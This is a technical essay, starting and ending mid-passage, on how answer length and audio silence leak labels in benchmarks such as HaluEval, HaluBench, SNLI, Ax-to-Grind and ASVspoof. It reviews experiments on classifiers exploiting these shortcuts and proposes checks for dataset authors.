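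An analysis published online in January 2025 gives the accuracy of the best single length cut-off for each part. In the question-answering part, the cut-off is 27 characters, and any longer answer is classified as hallucinated. The last column shows the scores that Li and colleagues report for ChatGPT (GPT-3.5).

| Part of HaluEval | One length cut-off | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 93.3% | 62.6% |
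| Dialogue | 82.6% | 72.4% |
| Summarization | 67.4% | 58.5% |

The length figures for dialogue and summarization may be swapped. The analysis gives a cut-off of 284 characters for dialogue and 100 for summaries, although news summaries are usually longer than chat replies. It also describes the length difference as larger for summaries, which doesn't fit the lower accuracy reported for them. If the figures are swapped, the length cut-off actually beats GPT-3.5 by 24 points on summaries and loses to it by 5 points on dialogue.

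The result for question answering doesn't depend on this. By the formula for cumulative curves, an accuracy of 93.3% with one length cut-off means that the two length distributions share at most about 13% of their area. The models that Li and colleagues tested scored well below 93.3%. Without added facts, the best was Claude 2, at 69.8%. With relevant facts from Wikipedia, GPT-3.5 got 76.8%.

With thousands of items and a single cut-off, it hardly matters that the same items served to choose the rule and to score it. Namjoo and colleagues confirm this with cross-validation. Their classifier on six surface measures gets an AUC of 0.973 and an accuracy of 94.4% on held-out answers. They also removed the measures of length and regularity, which are word count, average word length and the share of words that aren't repeats. Doing this for three benchmarks shows how much the size of a leak can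 vary:

| Benchmark | AUC, all six measures | AUC without length and regularity |
|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, question answering | 0.973 | 0.544 |
| VitaminC (checking claims against evidence) | 0.550 | 0.503 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.525 | 0.500 |

These measures account for most of what the classifier could exploit in all three benchmarks. The leak in BoolQ is too small to distort results much, but the one in HaluEval is large enough for a classifier to solve most of the question-answering part. The medical benchmark MedHallu also pairs published text with false answers from a model. Word count alone gives an AUC of 0.710 there and all six measures together give 0.821, so length is only part of the problem.

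Namjoo and colleagues credit *The Illusion of Progress* with first documenting the length difference in HaluEval. That paper came out in August 2025, seven months after the analysis with the three cut-offs. It is mainly about models' free-form answers and mentions HaluEval briefly as further evidence that hallucinations tend to be long.

HaluEval is poor evidence that false answers tend to be longer than correct ones, because its correct and false answers come from different sources. The correct answers are short reference answers from an older dataset, while ChatGPT wrote the false ones. If ChatGPT had also written the correct answers, they might have been just as long.

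The flaw has spread to at least one other benchmark, HaluBench. Of its 14,900 test examples, 10,000 come word for word from the question-answering part of HaluEval, with the original labels. On those 10,000, the classifier of Namjoo and colleagues gets an AUC of 0.971 without reading the question or the text the answer should be based on. A surface rule that was right on 94% of them and on half of the remaining 4,900 would score about 80% on all of HaluBench. The overall average length per class might show a smaller gap than the one in the HaluEval part, so it makes sense to check each source of a combined benchmark separately.

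### Which class is the long one?

GPT-3.5 scored 62.6% on questions where a length rule scores 93.3%, so it can't have been making good use of length. Li and colleagues report that it failed to recognise 3,109 hallucinated answers. If half of the 10,000 test items were hallucinated, it missed about 62% of them and wrongly flagged about 13% of the correct answers. The length rule would have caught nearly all of the hallucinated ones. GPT-3.5 did flag long answers more often than short ones, so it may have used length to some extent, but it could also have recognised some of the false answers as false.

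A likely reason is that GPT-3.5 had no training on HaluEval's labels. Without labelled examples, a system can detect differences in answer length but has no basis for choosing between "long means hallucinated" and "short means hallucinated". One of these rules scores 93.3% on the questions and the other 6.7%, so choosing between them at random gives 50% on average.

A model can also associate length with a label without seeing labelled examples. It may have learned from internet text that detailed answers are usually careful, or that people who invent things over-explain. This association raises the model's score if it matches the pattern in the benchmark, but if the pattern is reversed, it lowers the score and the benchmark understates the model's ability.

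A model can get information about a benchmark's labels in several ways. Developers may train it on items from the benchmark, as is normal when they build a dedicated hallucination detector. They may put labelled examples in the prompt. Or they may try many prompts and keep the one with the best score, which passes on a little information about the labels each time. The prompt Li and colleagues used for questions contained labelled examples. In the two they print, the answer without a hallucination is three words long and the hallucinated answer is 22. This was apparently not enough for GPT-3.5 to learn the length rule.

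HaluEval's length difference probably did little to inflate GPT-3.5's original score on questions, but a detector trained on the same data could score above 90% without learning anything about truth.

### Training on classes of different length

Experiments that control the length difference show that trained models learn to use it. Baillargeon, Cossette and Lamontagne (2022) wrote *Preventing RNN from Using Sequence Length as a Feature* after training a model to identify catastrophic insurance claims and trying to learn which risk factors it had found. The model relied mostly on the size of the file, because catastrophic claims contained about 300 documents on average and ordinary ones about 50.

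They then tested recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and update a memory as they go. In one experiment, the "texts" were sequences of random numbers, so only their length carried information about the class. The last column below is the highest accuracy possible using length alone, computed from the overlap of the two length distributions.

| Overlap of lengths | Accuracy of the network | Ceiling for length |
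|---|---|---|
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 80% | 51% | 60% |
| 50% | 71% | 75% |
| 10% | 95% | 95% |
| 0% | 100% | 100% |

With an overlap of 50% or less, the network gained almost all the accuracy that length alone could provide. With an overlap of 80%, it gained almost none, although a simple length cut-off would have reached 60%. So a neural network's failure to beat chance is weaker evidence that lengths match than the failure of a length-only classifier.

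Random sequences leave a network nothing but length to learn from. To see what happens when the content is informative too, Baillargeon and colleagues used Amazon reviews, labelled positive or negative. From the training data they removed all negative reviews with fewer than 90 tokens and all positive ones with more than 79, so that every negative review was longer than every positive one. The network could have learned to read the reviews, as an otherwise identical network did on the full data, with 94.7% accuracy. They tested both networks on several sets of reviews:

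| Test reviews | Trained on all reviews | Trained on the altered set |
|---|---|---|
| All | 94.7% | 53.2% |
| Long negative, short positive | 95.1% | 100.0% |
| Short negative, long positive | 94.1% | 7.0% |
| The same as the previous row, with lengths changed | 92.8% | 90.4% |

For the last row, they took the reviews on which the network had scored 7.0%, shortened the long positive ones and lengthened the short negative ones by repeating their text. Accuracy rose to 90.4%, even though neither change added information about whether the customer was happy. This is strong evidence that the network used length.

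The 100% in the second row is higher than the 95.1% scored by the network trained on all reviews, so a developer whose training and test data had the same length difference would prefer the worse model. Penalizing large weights during training reduced the problem but did not remove it. Accuracy on short negative and long positive reviews rose from 7.0% to 63.9%.

Baillargeon and Lamontagne repeated the experiment with transformers, the type of network behind current language models. They trained RoBERTa, a 2019 model, on Amazon and Yelp reviews whose lengths did not overlap between classes. It classified every test review correctly when the lengths followed the training pattern and every one incorrectly when they were reversed. On the unaltered test sets it scored 53.4% for Amazon and 56.0% for Yelp, almost exactly the 54% and 56.5% achievable from length alone, so the model behaved like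 a length cut-off. Three other transformers gave nearly the same result on Yelp.

Length also gave the label away in natural language inference. When all entailments in the training data were short, all neutral pairs medium and all contradictions long, RoBERTa scored 100% on test pairs that followed this pattern. It scored 13.3% on pairs that broke the pattern, well below the 33% expected from guessing.

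Real benchmarks rarely separate lengths so completely, so the results for partial overlap matter more. These are the figures for Amazon:

| Overlap in training data | Ceiling for length in training data | Accuracy, lengths as in training | Accuracy, lengths reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% (unaltered) | 54% | 95% | 94% |
| 80% | 60% | 97% | 77% |
| 50% | 75% | 98% | 38% |
| 25% | 87.5% | 99% | 15% |
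| 0% | 100% | 100% | 0% |

At 80% overlap, a review's content predicts its label far better than its length does, yet the model still lost 20 points when the lengths were reversed. At the natural overlap of 92%, the difference was only one point. This partly supports dataset authors who report similar lengths and consider that sufficient, at least if the whole distributions are similar.

The way Baillargeon and Lamontagne reduced the overlap may exaggerate the effect, though. To get 80%, they left only positive reviews below 40 tokens and only negative ones above 200, so length alone determined the label in those ranges. Such a pattern may be easier to learn than a slight shift across all lengths. Each figure also comes from a single training run.

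They also tested which part of the network was responsible. Training only the layer that turns tokens into vectors had no effect, although this layer also encodes each token's position. Training only the final classification layer gave 98% on the usual lengths and 51% on reversed ones. The rest of the network was unchanged from its general pretraining, so its output must already have contained length information that a small classifier could use.

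### Labelled examples in the prompt

Instead of training a language model, users often put a few labelled examples in the prompt, a method called in-context learning. Schoch and Ji (2025), in *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases*, tested whether models learn to predict labels from text length this way. They tested five models, with 2.7 to 8 billion parameters, on seven two-class datasets covering inference, sentiment and paraphrase.

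A typical prompt contained 16 examples, the eight longest from one class and the eight shortest from the other. Schoch and Ji sorted the test items into six groups by length and measured accuracy for each class in each group. If a model has learned that class A items are short, it should classify short class A items well and long ones badly. This pattern appeared across models and was weaker or absent when the examples were chosen at random.

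The effect generally began at around eight examples and grew with more. This may be why the few examples in HaluEval's prompt had so little influence, though GPT-3.5 was not among the models tested. On one inference dataset, a difference of about three tokens between the average lengths of the two classes was enough to produce the effect. In a family of models with 350 million to 6.7 billion parameters, size made no consistent difference.

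Schoch and Ji also fine-tuned models on 200 examples with a length difference, so that the bias was in the weights before the model saw any prompt. Sixteen randomly chosen examples in the prompt then largely cancelled it. Examples with the opposite length difference gave the model the opposite bias.

They expect larger models to behave the same way but only had the hardware to test small ones. Their main setup is also a worst case, because nobody would normally pick the longest and shortest items as examples. But random examples from a benchmark like HaluEval would come close to that, since nearly all of its false answers to questions are longer than nearly all the correct ones.

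### Easy and hard items in SNLI

The experiments above altered the data to create a length difference. Gururangan and colleagues used the original SNLI data to test whether existing models relied on artifacts. They trained a simple classifier that uses only the words and word pairs of the hypothesis, without the premise, and it labeled 67% of the test items correctly. They called these items easy and the remaining 33% hard, and scored three leading models of the time on both sets.

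| Model | All items | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% |

All three models lose more than 20 points on the hard items. Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the models rely heavily on artifacts in the hypothesis.

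The drop is suggestive, but the hard items may be harder for anyone, perhaps because their wording is unusual or their label is debatable. They also aren't a neutral sample, because the simple classifier mislabeled each one based on its wording. Even a model that gave the hypothesis only a little weight would do worse on them. It would help to train a model on data without these artifacts and test it on the same two sets, because any drop would then have to come from the items' difficulty.

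The simple classifier gets 0% on the hard items by definition, while the three models get about 70%, so they must also be using the premise or some pattern in the hypothesis that the classifier missed. Because the classifier uses words, not length, we can't tell from the drop in accuracy how much of the problem is due to length.

### Cutting fake-news articles to 50 words

*When Benchmarks Mislead* examines the effect of length in Ax-to-Grind, a collection of 10,083 Urdu news items, about half of them fake. The fake items average 117 words and the real ones 35. A transformer trained on this collection gets an F1 score of 0.929 on held-out items. When every item was cut to at most 50 words, a newly trained model scored 0.922. The paper concludes that length inflates the score only marginally.

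This conclusion doesn't follow, because a cap of 50 words leaves much of the length difference in place. Real items average 35 words, so many of them are below the cap and stay as short as they were. Take any rule that calls an item fake if its length $L$ is more than $t$ words, with $t$ below 50. Since

$$\min(L, 50) > t \iff L > t,$$

the rule gives every item the same label before and after the cut. If the first model had relied entirely on a cut-off at 40 words, the second could have learned the same cut-off and scored exactly the same.

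The small drop could equally mean that length mattered very little to begin with. The median item has only 39 tokens, or roughly 30 words, so a minority of very long items must be raising the fake class's average. About a tenth of all items have more than 193 tokens. If all of these were fake and length didn't help classify the rest, a rule based on length would be right only 60% of the time. The study doesn't report the score of a length-only classifier, which would have shown how strong the cue is.

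Retraining is also a problem because the second model's score measures how much a model can learn from the first 50 words, including how many there are, rather than what the first model relied on.

The study also argues that the first model used length. On another Urdu collection, where real and fake articles both average 160 to 170 words, the model called 99.7% of the articles fake. A length rule learned from Ax-to-Grind would do the same, since all those articles are long by Ax-to-Grind's standards. The study reports a macro F1 of 0.005 and argues that only a rule unrelated to content could score that low, because an ordinary failure to generalise would give about 0.50.

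That number is probably a mistake. Macro F1 is the average of the F1 scores of the two classes. The model called 38 of 13,388 articles real, and the reported accuracy of 50.1% implies that about 17 of these were correct. The F1 score is then

$$\frac{2 \times 17}{38 + 6677} \approx 0.005$$

for the real class and about 0.67 for the fake class, which makes a macro F1 of about 0.34. Any model that gives nearly the same answer every time would get about this score on two equal classes, whatever the reason for its answers.

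Some evidence also counts against length as the explanation. The study trained the same type of model on WELFake, an English collection, and tested it on another English collection. That model also gave nearly the same answer to every article, and its accuracy was 50.0%. WELFake articles are so long that the model's 256-token limit probably hid most of the length difference. If a model can fail this way with little access to length, the Urdu model's failure is weak evidence that length was to blame. The two Urdu collections also differ in sources and topics.

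Some of the signal in Ax-to-Grind comes from content. A model trained only on the other Urdu collection, where average lengths are nearly equal, labels 77.3% of Ax-to-Grind items correctly. It is still unclear how much of the gap between 77.3% and 92.9% is due to length. One could test this by lengthening the short real articles with repeated text, as Baillargeon and colleagues did with reviews, and running the model trained on full articles on them without retraining it. If it then labeled many of them fake, length would be the likely reason.

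## Spoken duration and silence in audio benchmarks

Two classes of recordings can have the same total duration but differ greatly in how that time is divided between speech and silence. In the best-known benchmark for detecting synthetic speech, total duration barely separates genuine recordings from fake ones, but the length of the silence before the first word is enough to classify about 85% of them correctly.

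### The parts of a duration

For a recording of one person speaking, the duration $T$ is

$$T = s_{\text{start}} + \frac{W}{r} + p + s_{\text{end}}$$

where $s_{\text{start}}$ and $s_{\text{end}}$ are the silences at the two edges, $W$ is the number of words, $r$ is the speaking rate in words per second of actual talking, and $p$ is the total length of the pauses in between. In *CASPER* (2025), a dataset of spontaneous speech, talking took up about 78% of the recorded time, so the other terms made up more than a fifth.

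The travel group reported mean durations of 24.6 and 24.1 seconds. Those averages could have come from these parts, which are as invented as the group itself:

| Class | Silence at start | Talking | Pauses | Silence at end | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real trip | 0.4 s | 19.0 s | 4.8 s | 0.4 s | 24.6 s |
| Invented trip | 2.0 s | 15.6 s | 4.5 s | 2.0 s | 24.1 s |

The word counts are still 61.8 and 60.9, as in the group's own table. But the people describing invented trips now speak at 3.9 words per second instead of 3.25, and their files contain five times as much silence at the start and end. The faster speech offsets the extra silence, so the difference in silence doesn't show in the total duration.

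The parts of a recording's duration vary much less if a single synthetic voice reads every text. Its speaking rate is nearly constant, its pauses mostly follow the punctuation, and the software usually leaves about the same silence at the edges. Duration is then roughly $a + bW$, where $W$ is the number of words and $a$ and $b$ are constants, so a cut-off on seconds sorts the items almost exactly as a cut-off on words would. In such a dataset, checking that both words and seconds match is effectively a single check. Duration adds information beyond word count when recordings come from different speakers, rooms, devices or editing software, and it can leak the label when the classes draw on those sources unequally.

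### Leading silence in ASVspoof 2019

ASVspoof is a series of public challenges on detecting fake speech. The genuine recordings in the 2019 data are of people reading English sentences. The fakes come from text-to-speech systems and from voice conversion systems, which make a recording of one person sound like another. The evaluation set has 7,355 genuine recordings and 63,882 fakes, not counting replayed recordings, which were a separate task.

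*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* reported that the genuine recordings have much longer silences at both ends than most of the fakes. The difference arises because silences of arbitrary length make text-to-speech systems harder to train, so developers usually trim them from the training data, and the finished system produces speech without them. *Do Layer Rankings Survive Silence Trimming?* (Elabid and Arar, 2026) reported a median leading silence in the evaluation set of 0.77 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.05 seconds for fakes.

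The 2021 study trained a small neural network whose only input was the length of the leading silence. Its equal error rate (EER) was 15.1% on the evaluation set, where guessing gives 50%, but 31.1% on the development set, which contains fakes from other systems. The size of the leak therefore depends on which synthesis systems a dataset includes, and a check on one part of the data can miss most of it.

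Comparing total durations would probably not have raised suspicion. Elabid and Arar tested a classifier given only how far each file fell short of four seconds, and its EER was between 41.6% and 48.9% on every set they used. This measure treats all files longer than four seconds alike, so it isn't a complete test of duration, but it is a far weaker predictor than leading silence.

### Trimming the training data, the test data or both

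The network with one input shows that silence is an available cue. The 2021 study also used several interventions to test whether ordinary detectors use it.

The most direct experiment changed only the test recordings. An LSTM (a type of recurrent network) trained on unaltered audio had an EER of 7.35%. With the silence trimmed from the start and end of the test recordings, the same network's EER rose to 35.32%. This isolates how much that particular model depends on the edges of the recording, though part of the rise could be because the network was never trained on trimmed recordings.

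Trimming the training data instead tests how well a model can do without ever learning the cue. The error rate of RawNet2, a raw-waveform detector and official baseline for the 2021 challenge, rose from 3.6% to 15.5%. As with the Urdu news items cut to 50 words, retraining can't show what the original model relied on, but it does show that RawNet2 couldn't fully replace the silence with other cues in the recordings.

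The study also trained three networks on audio in which every recording was either trimmed or cut to a random slice of 2.4 seconds. A random slice may miss the edge of the recording, so the length of the silence no longer reliably predicts the label.

| Network | Unaltered | Trimmed | Random slices |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 5.9% | 27.2% | 24.7% |
| CNN with recurrent layers | 7.5% | 26.3% | 20.0% |
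| LSTM | 8.3% | 27.3% | 19.1% |

Without reliable access to the silence, all three did worse than the tiny network that received a single number. Slicing also discards speech, which could explain some of the loss in the last column. But trimming at 40 decibels below the loudest moment removes little speech, and it reduced performance even more.

On the development set, however, trimming raised the second network's error only from 0.15% to 0.68%. The fakes in the development set come from the same six systems as the training data, while 11 of the 13 systems in the evaluation set are new. Probably the network learned the peculiarities of the six training systems, and silence was the main thing it learned that also worked on new ones. That would be a problem for a benchmark meant to test detection of unfamiliar fakes.

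Elabid and Arar filled in all four combinations of trimmed and unaltered audio for a newer type of detector. They took WavLM, a network pretrained on 960 hours of speech, kept its weights fixed, and trained a small classifier on the output of each of its 12 layers. These are the EERs for one version of the classifier on the fourth layer:

| | Tested on unaltered audio | Tested on trimmed audio |
|---|---|---|
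| **Trained on unaltered audio** | 1.48% | 7.75% |
| **Trained on trimmed audio** | 5.37% | 5.99% |

Trimming only the test audio lowers performance by 6.3 percentage points. Training on trimmed audio as well recovers 1.8 of them, which is roughly the part due to unfamiliar input. The other 4.5 points reflect information that the classifier got from the edges of the recordings and couldn't get from the rest. Restoring the silence barely affects the classifier trained on trimmed audio.

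The 2021 study doesn't make clear whether the test audio for the RawNet2 result was trimmed too. This probably matters little, since the WavLM results in the table differ by only 0.6 points between trimmed and untrimmed test audio.

The effect also varies between synthesis systems as expected if silence is the cause. Text-to-speech system A10 was the most affected. Trimming silence raised the WavLM classifiers' EER on its fakes from 3–4.5% to 20–29%. Voice conversion starts from a human recording and can keep its silences. For the three voice conversion systems, trimming changed the EER by about one percentage point or less, and for one of them the EER fell.

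Trimming can leave some silence behind. If a click or a breath comes before a pause, the software cuts at that sound and keeps the pause. After trimming at 40 decibels, a classifier that received only the remaining silence still had an EER of 33 to 36%. Elabid and Arar also tried a stricter threshold of 15 decibels, which removed about 54% of a typical genuine recording and may also have removed quiet speech.

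### The length of silence and its content

*Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden* treats silence as valid evidence because it contains faint background noise and traces of the microphone, which a synthesis system may fail to reproduce. The length of the silence is poor evidence, because anyone can add or remove a second of it without changing whether the speech is genuine.

Trimming removes both at once, so the experiments above cannot show how much of the damage comes from each. Some later evidence comes from the 2021 edition of the challenge, in which the organisers secretly included recordings from which software had removed all non-speech, including pauses within sentences. *ASVspoof 2021* (2022) reports that the ten best systems did substantially worse on these recordings, and that the drop was larger for text-to-speech than for voice conversion.

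Systems also did notably worse without the non-speech parts in a separate task about replay, where an attacker plays a recording of somebody's voice through a loudspeaker. Replaying a recording doesn't change its duration, so the length of the silences can't distinguish the classes, and the drop in performance suggests that their content was useful. This evidence isn't conclusive, because joining fragments of speech together also produces odd audio that the detectors had never been trained on. The organisers agree with the earlier study that the content of silence may be legitimate evidence, but that its length is a property of the database and shouldn't help.

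They also found that silence can distinguish one source of genuine speech from another. The 2021 task on compressed audio added recordings from two earlier voice conversion challenges, held in 2018 and 2020. The organisers used the share of non-speech in each recording as if it were a detector's score, and compared the result with the performance of real systems. The last column shows the system that came first:

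| Source of the genuine recordings | EER of non-speech share | EER of the best system |
|---|---|---|
| ASVspoof 2019 | 10.4% | 0.6% |
| 2018 challenge | 44.2% | 23.4% |
| 2020 challenge | 51.1% | 17.0% |
| All three | 37.6% | 15.6% |

Every row uses the same fakes. The winning system was almost perfect when the genuine recordings came from the collection it was trained on, but it often mistook genuine recordings from elsewhere for fakes. The share of non-speech separates genuine ASVspoof recordings from genuine 2018 recordings with an EER of 11.9%, which is better than its 25.0% for separating genuine from fake recordings within ASVspoof 2019.

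The organisers suspect that the systems had partly learned to recognise genuine speech by the silences typical of ASVspoof. However, the two columns match only loosely. The winner did worse on the 2018 recordings than on those from 2020, although non-speech share was slightly more informative for the 2018 recordings. Microphones, rooms and speakers also differ between the sources, and the comparison can't separate their effects from those of silence.

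A silence rule learned from one dataset can even favor the wrong class in another. In-the-Wild is a collection of genuine and fake recordings of public figures. Its median leading silence is 0.00 seconds for genuine recordings and 0.24 seconds for fakes. Elabid and Arar tested a silence-only classifier trained on ASVspoof 2019 on this collection, and its EER was between 49% and 58%.

### ASVspoof 5

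The fifth edition of the challenge, in 2024, has longer recordings and a new set of synthesis systems. Martín-Doñas, Roselló and colleagues (2024) report in *ASASVIcomtech* that genuine recordings in the training set are spread about evenly between 10 and 20 seconds, while the fakes cluster around 11 seconds. Most training files start with speech immediately, and those that don't are either genuine or come from two of the eight synthesis systems.

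They didn't fit a length-only classifier, but their figures allow a rough estimate of its accuracy. The training recordings average 11.9 seconds with a standard deviation of 3.0, and about 10% are genuine. If the genuine recordings are uniformly distributed between 10 and 20 seconds, the fakes must average about 11.6 seconds with a standard deviation of about 2.8. A rule that labels recordings longer than 14 seconds as genuine would correctly identify 60% of genuine recordings and mislabel about 19% of fakes, if the fakes' durations are close to normally distributed. With classes of equal size, its accuracy would be about 70%.

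In the development set, the recordings are shorter, most classes have similar durations, and there is almost no delay before the speech. A model that learns the 14-second rule from the ASVspoof 5 training data therefore gains nothing from it on the development set, and its score may understate what the same architecture could do with better training data. In the 2019 data, by contrast, a model could learn the silence rule in training and use it in testing, so its score was too high.

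*An Intervention-Based Framework for Shortcut Diagnosis in Spoofing Countermeasures* (Rubio, Bello and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar mismatch between training and evaluation data. The organisers trimmed non-speech and evened out the energy in the evaluation recordings but left the differences in the training recordings. This keeps the shortcut from inflating benchmark scores, but models can still learn it.

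### Adding silence instead of removing it

Rubio and colleagues set two conditions for calling a feature a shortcut. It must correlate with the label in the training data because of how the files were produced, and the model's internal representation must encode it. The first condition is close to a cue being available, and the second to the model using it. To test the second condition, they changed recordings and measured how much the detector's performance fell.

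Their main argument is that a change to the audio is more informative if it leaves the speech intact. If a filter removes all sound below 2 kilohertz and the detector fails, it may have lost either a shortcut or real evidence about the speech. This filter hurt all their models when they applied it to both classes, which they attribute to lost evidence. Adding silence before the first word doesn't alter the speech, so it should hardly change the output of a detector that relies on the speech.

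Researchers added four seconds of silence to the start of the fakes in the ASVspoof 2019 evaluation set. The detectors combined XLS-R, another large pretrained speech network, with a classifier. Some had been trained on recordings with artificial noise, and others on recordings with a wider range of random changes, including trimmed silence. The cost is a weighted combination of the two kinds of error, and the table's last column is computed from the two before it.

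| Training | Cost, unaltered | Relative change | Cost with added silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 data, noise | 0.004 | +63.73 | 0.26 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, noise | 0.006 | +15.60 | 0.10 |
| 2019 data, varied changes | 0.203 | +0.49 | 0.30 |
| 2019 and ASVspoof 5 data, varied changes | 0.261 | −0.22 | 0.20 |

The first detector's cost rose more than sixtyfold. Adding the same silence to the genuine recordings as well gave almost the same result (+63.07), as would be expected if the detector treats leading silence as a sign of genuine speech. It would still classify the genuine recordings correctly but would also accept the fakes. Rubio and colleagues conclude that the noise-trained detectors depend on this shortcut and that training with trimmed silence removes the dependence.

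The relative figures exaggerate the contrast, because even a small absolute increase is large relative to a cost of 0.004. With the silence added, the first detector's cost is about 0.26, slightly lower than the 0.30 of the supposedly robust detector in the third row. The robust detectors react less to the silence but make far more errors even without it, a trade-off that Rubio and colleagues acknowledge. They also stress that adding the ASVspoof 5 training data didn't remove the dependence, which is true, but the cost with added silence did fall from 0.26 to 0.10.

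The detectors take in about four seconds of audio, and the paper doesn't specify whether the four seconds of silence were added before or after the recordings were cut to that length. If the silence was added first, the cut could have removed much of the speech. The detectors in the last two rows reacted only slightly, which suggests that enough speech remained, but a test with half a second of silence would be easier to interpret.

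### A silence of 25 milliseconds

In video datasets, the leak can be too short to notice. FakeAVCeleb and AV-Deepfake1M are two widely used collections of genuine and manipulated videos of celebrities. Smeu, Boldisor and colleagues (2024), in *Circumventing shortcuts in audio-visual deepfake detection datasets with unsupervised learning*, compared genuine videos with videos whose sound and picture are both fake. The fakes start with 25 to 30 milliseconds of silence, while the genuine videos have background noise from the start. Ranking videos by the length of this silence gives an AUC of 98.4% on FakeAVCeleb and 98.2% on AV-Deepfake1M.

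Here the generated clips had the longer silence, whereas in ASVspoof the genuine recordings did. Smeu and colleagues didn't have access to the production process, but they suspect that the generated sound was slightly shorter than the picture and that something filled the gap. If so, the total durations would match exactly. Even if they differed by 25 milliseconds, that is only 0.25% of a ten-second clip, and a table of mean durations rounded to a tenth of a second would not show it.

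They then trimmed the opening silence from the test videos, without retraining any model:

| Detector | FakeAVCeleb | After trimming | AV-Deepfake1M | After trimming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading silence only | 98.4% | 54.8% | 98.2% | 50.6% |
| RawNet2 (sound) | 99.9% | 97.3% | 99.9% | 88.1% |
| MDS (sound and picture) | 90.4% | 73.8% | 99.2% | 54.9% |
| AVAD (sound and picture) | 95.2% | 95.2% | 52.9% | 52.9% |

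All figures are AUCs. MDS, which checks for mismatches between sound and picture, fell almost to chance on AV-Deepfake1M, so nearly all of its apparent success there came from the opening of the soundtrack. RawNet2's score fell much less, and on FakeAVCeleb it barely depended on the silence. AVAD could not learn the shortcut because its developers trained it only on genuine videos. Its score on AV-Deepfake1M was stable, but it was already close to chance and had little room to drop.

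The two datasets also have other leaks, which differ between them. Silence at the end of the file gives an AUC of over 99% on FakeAVCeleb and close to 50% on AV-Deepfake1M. The loudest moment in the file gives an AUC of 67.6% on FakeAVCeleb. Smeu and colleagues found neither kind of silence bias in two other collections, AVLips and DFDC, where the fakes keep their original sound.

### Identifying speakers when every word is the same

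Length can also reveal who is speaking. In *The Impact of Automatic Speech Transcription on Speaker Attribution*, Aggazzotti, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested whether models can tell from two transcripts of phone calls whether the same person was speaking, and how many transcription errors it takes to make this impossible. As an extreme case, they replaced every word with "lucubratory", which left only the number of utterances and the number of words in each.

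The five models still reached AUCs between 0.59 and 0.69, compared with a best score of 0.71 on the real transcripts. One model improved from 0.46 to 0.67. In this test, paired calls by the same person were on different topics and paired calls by different people were on the same topic, so relying on the words had lowered that model's score.

Aggazzotti and colleagues then cut all utterances to at most ten words, and every model dropped to chance. Limiting the number of utterances instead made almost no difference. So the useful information was how much a person says at a time, which stays fairly similar from one call to the next.

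Some of this regularity comes from how the transcribers divided speech into turns. In the version of the transcripts used for these tests, a speaker's turn continues if the other person briefly says "mm-hm". In another version, the interjection splits the turn in two, and the AUC fell from about 0.67 to about 0.57 when that version was used.

The experiment shows that the models can use utterance length when they have no other information. It doesn't show that they use it when they also have the words, as Aggazzotti and colleagues note. The experiment also measured length in words, not seconds. Still, the result is another reason to keep all of a speaker's recordings in either the training data or the test data.

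### What to compare besides total seconds

Many fake-speech researchers now control for silence. *Phonetically Explainable Speech Deepfake Detection* (2026) trims it from ASVspoof 2019 and ASVspoof 5. *Assessing the Impact of Speaker Identity in Speech Spoofing Detection* (2026) includes the 2021 recordings with non-speech removed among its tests. *LENS-DF* (2025) trims the edges of its source recordings and adjusts their loudness before combining them into longer ones.

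Other researchers give every recording the same length. *A Training-Efficient Transformer-Based Anti-Spoofing Network for Logical Access in ASVspoof 5* (2026) cuts long recordings to four seconds and repeats short ones until they fill that time. This removes total duration as a cue, but short recordings keep the silence at their edges, and repeating them copies that silence. In one of their systems, Martín-Doñas and colleagues took six-second excerpts from random positions in training and from the middle in testing. This also makes it harder for the system to learn from the delay at the start of a recording.

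These are mostly repairs by people who use the datasets. *STOPA* (2025), a database for tracing which system produced a fake recording, is a better model for people who make them. Before release, *STOPA* examined silence durations, peak amplitude, utterance duration and energy, and trimmed the edges of the recordings. It then used a speech recogniser to check that the trimming hadn't damaged the words.

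An author who wants to check an audio dataset could compare these measures between classes:

| Measure | How to obtain it |
|---|---|
| Silence before the first word and after the last | In milliseconds, with at least two loudness thresholds |
| Talking time | With software that detects speech |
| Speaking rate | Words divided by talking time |
| Number and total length of pauses | From the gaps between stretches of speech |
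| Length of each turn, in conversations | With the same rule for interruptions in every file |
| Loudest moment, in the first 30 milliseconds and overall | From the waveform |

Pauses and speaking rate need some judgement because the timing of words can carry emphasis and may be real evidence about the label, whereas silence at the start or end of a file almost never is.

Comparing the measures separately for training and test data, and for each recording source and synthesis system, makes sense because the leaks in ASVspoof differed so much between them. The length-only classifier should receive all the measures together. *Toward Interpretable Speech Deepfake Detection using Artifact-Specific Experts and Calibrated Detection Scores* (2026) builds such a check into the detector by adding a component that receives only the silence durations. The component's average output ranged from about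 −0.2 for some synthesis systems to 2.3 for others, on a scale where 0 means no evidence either way.

If the author then trims the recordings, the same classifier should be run again on the trimmed files, with silence measured at a different threshold from the one used for trimming. Otherwise the measured silence will be zero, because trimming has already removed everything that counts as silence at that threshold.

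## When length is real evidence about the label

To tell whether a link between length and label is real evidence or an artifact, one can ask whether it would persist if the data were collected and labelled differently, and whether it would persist in the setting where the classifier will be used.

A link between length and label can pass the first part and fail the second. Suppose the travel group's accounts of invented trips were still shorter than accounts of real ones when a new assistant recorded new speakers. The link would then have survived a change in data collection. It could still be useless to an insurance investigator who questions people with prepared stories, because a prepared lie may be as long as the truth.

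The test is easy to run on a small second sample. One trains a length-only classifier on the original data and scores it on the new data without refitting, because a refitted classifier could learn the opposite rule and still do well. The silence-only classifier trained on ASVspoof 2019 failed this test, scoring at about chance on recordings of public figures. The length rule for HaluEval would probably fail too if the same model wrote both the correct and the false answers.

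### False answers in free generation

*The Illusion of Progress* removes that last problem by having each model write all of its own answers, true and false. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answered questions from three datasets, and GPT-4o mini judged whether the answers were correct. The table gives AUCs for detecting false answers, averaged over the datasets. Semantic entropy samples several answers to a question, groups them by meaning and measures how widely they are spread across the groups. Eigenscore measures how much the model's internal states differ between the samples.

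| Detector | Llama | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| Length of one answer | 0.671 | 0.693 |
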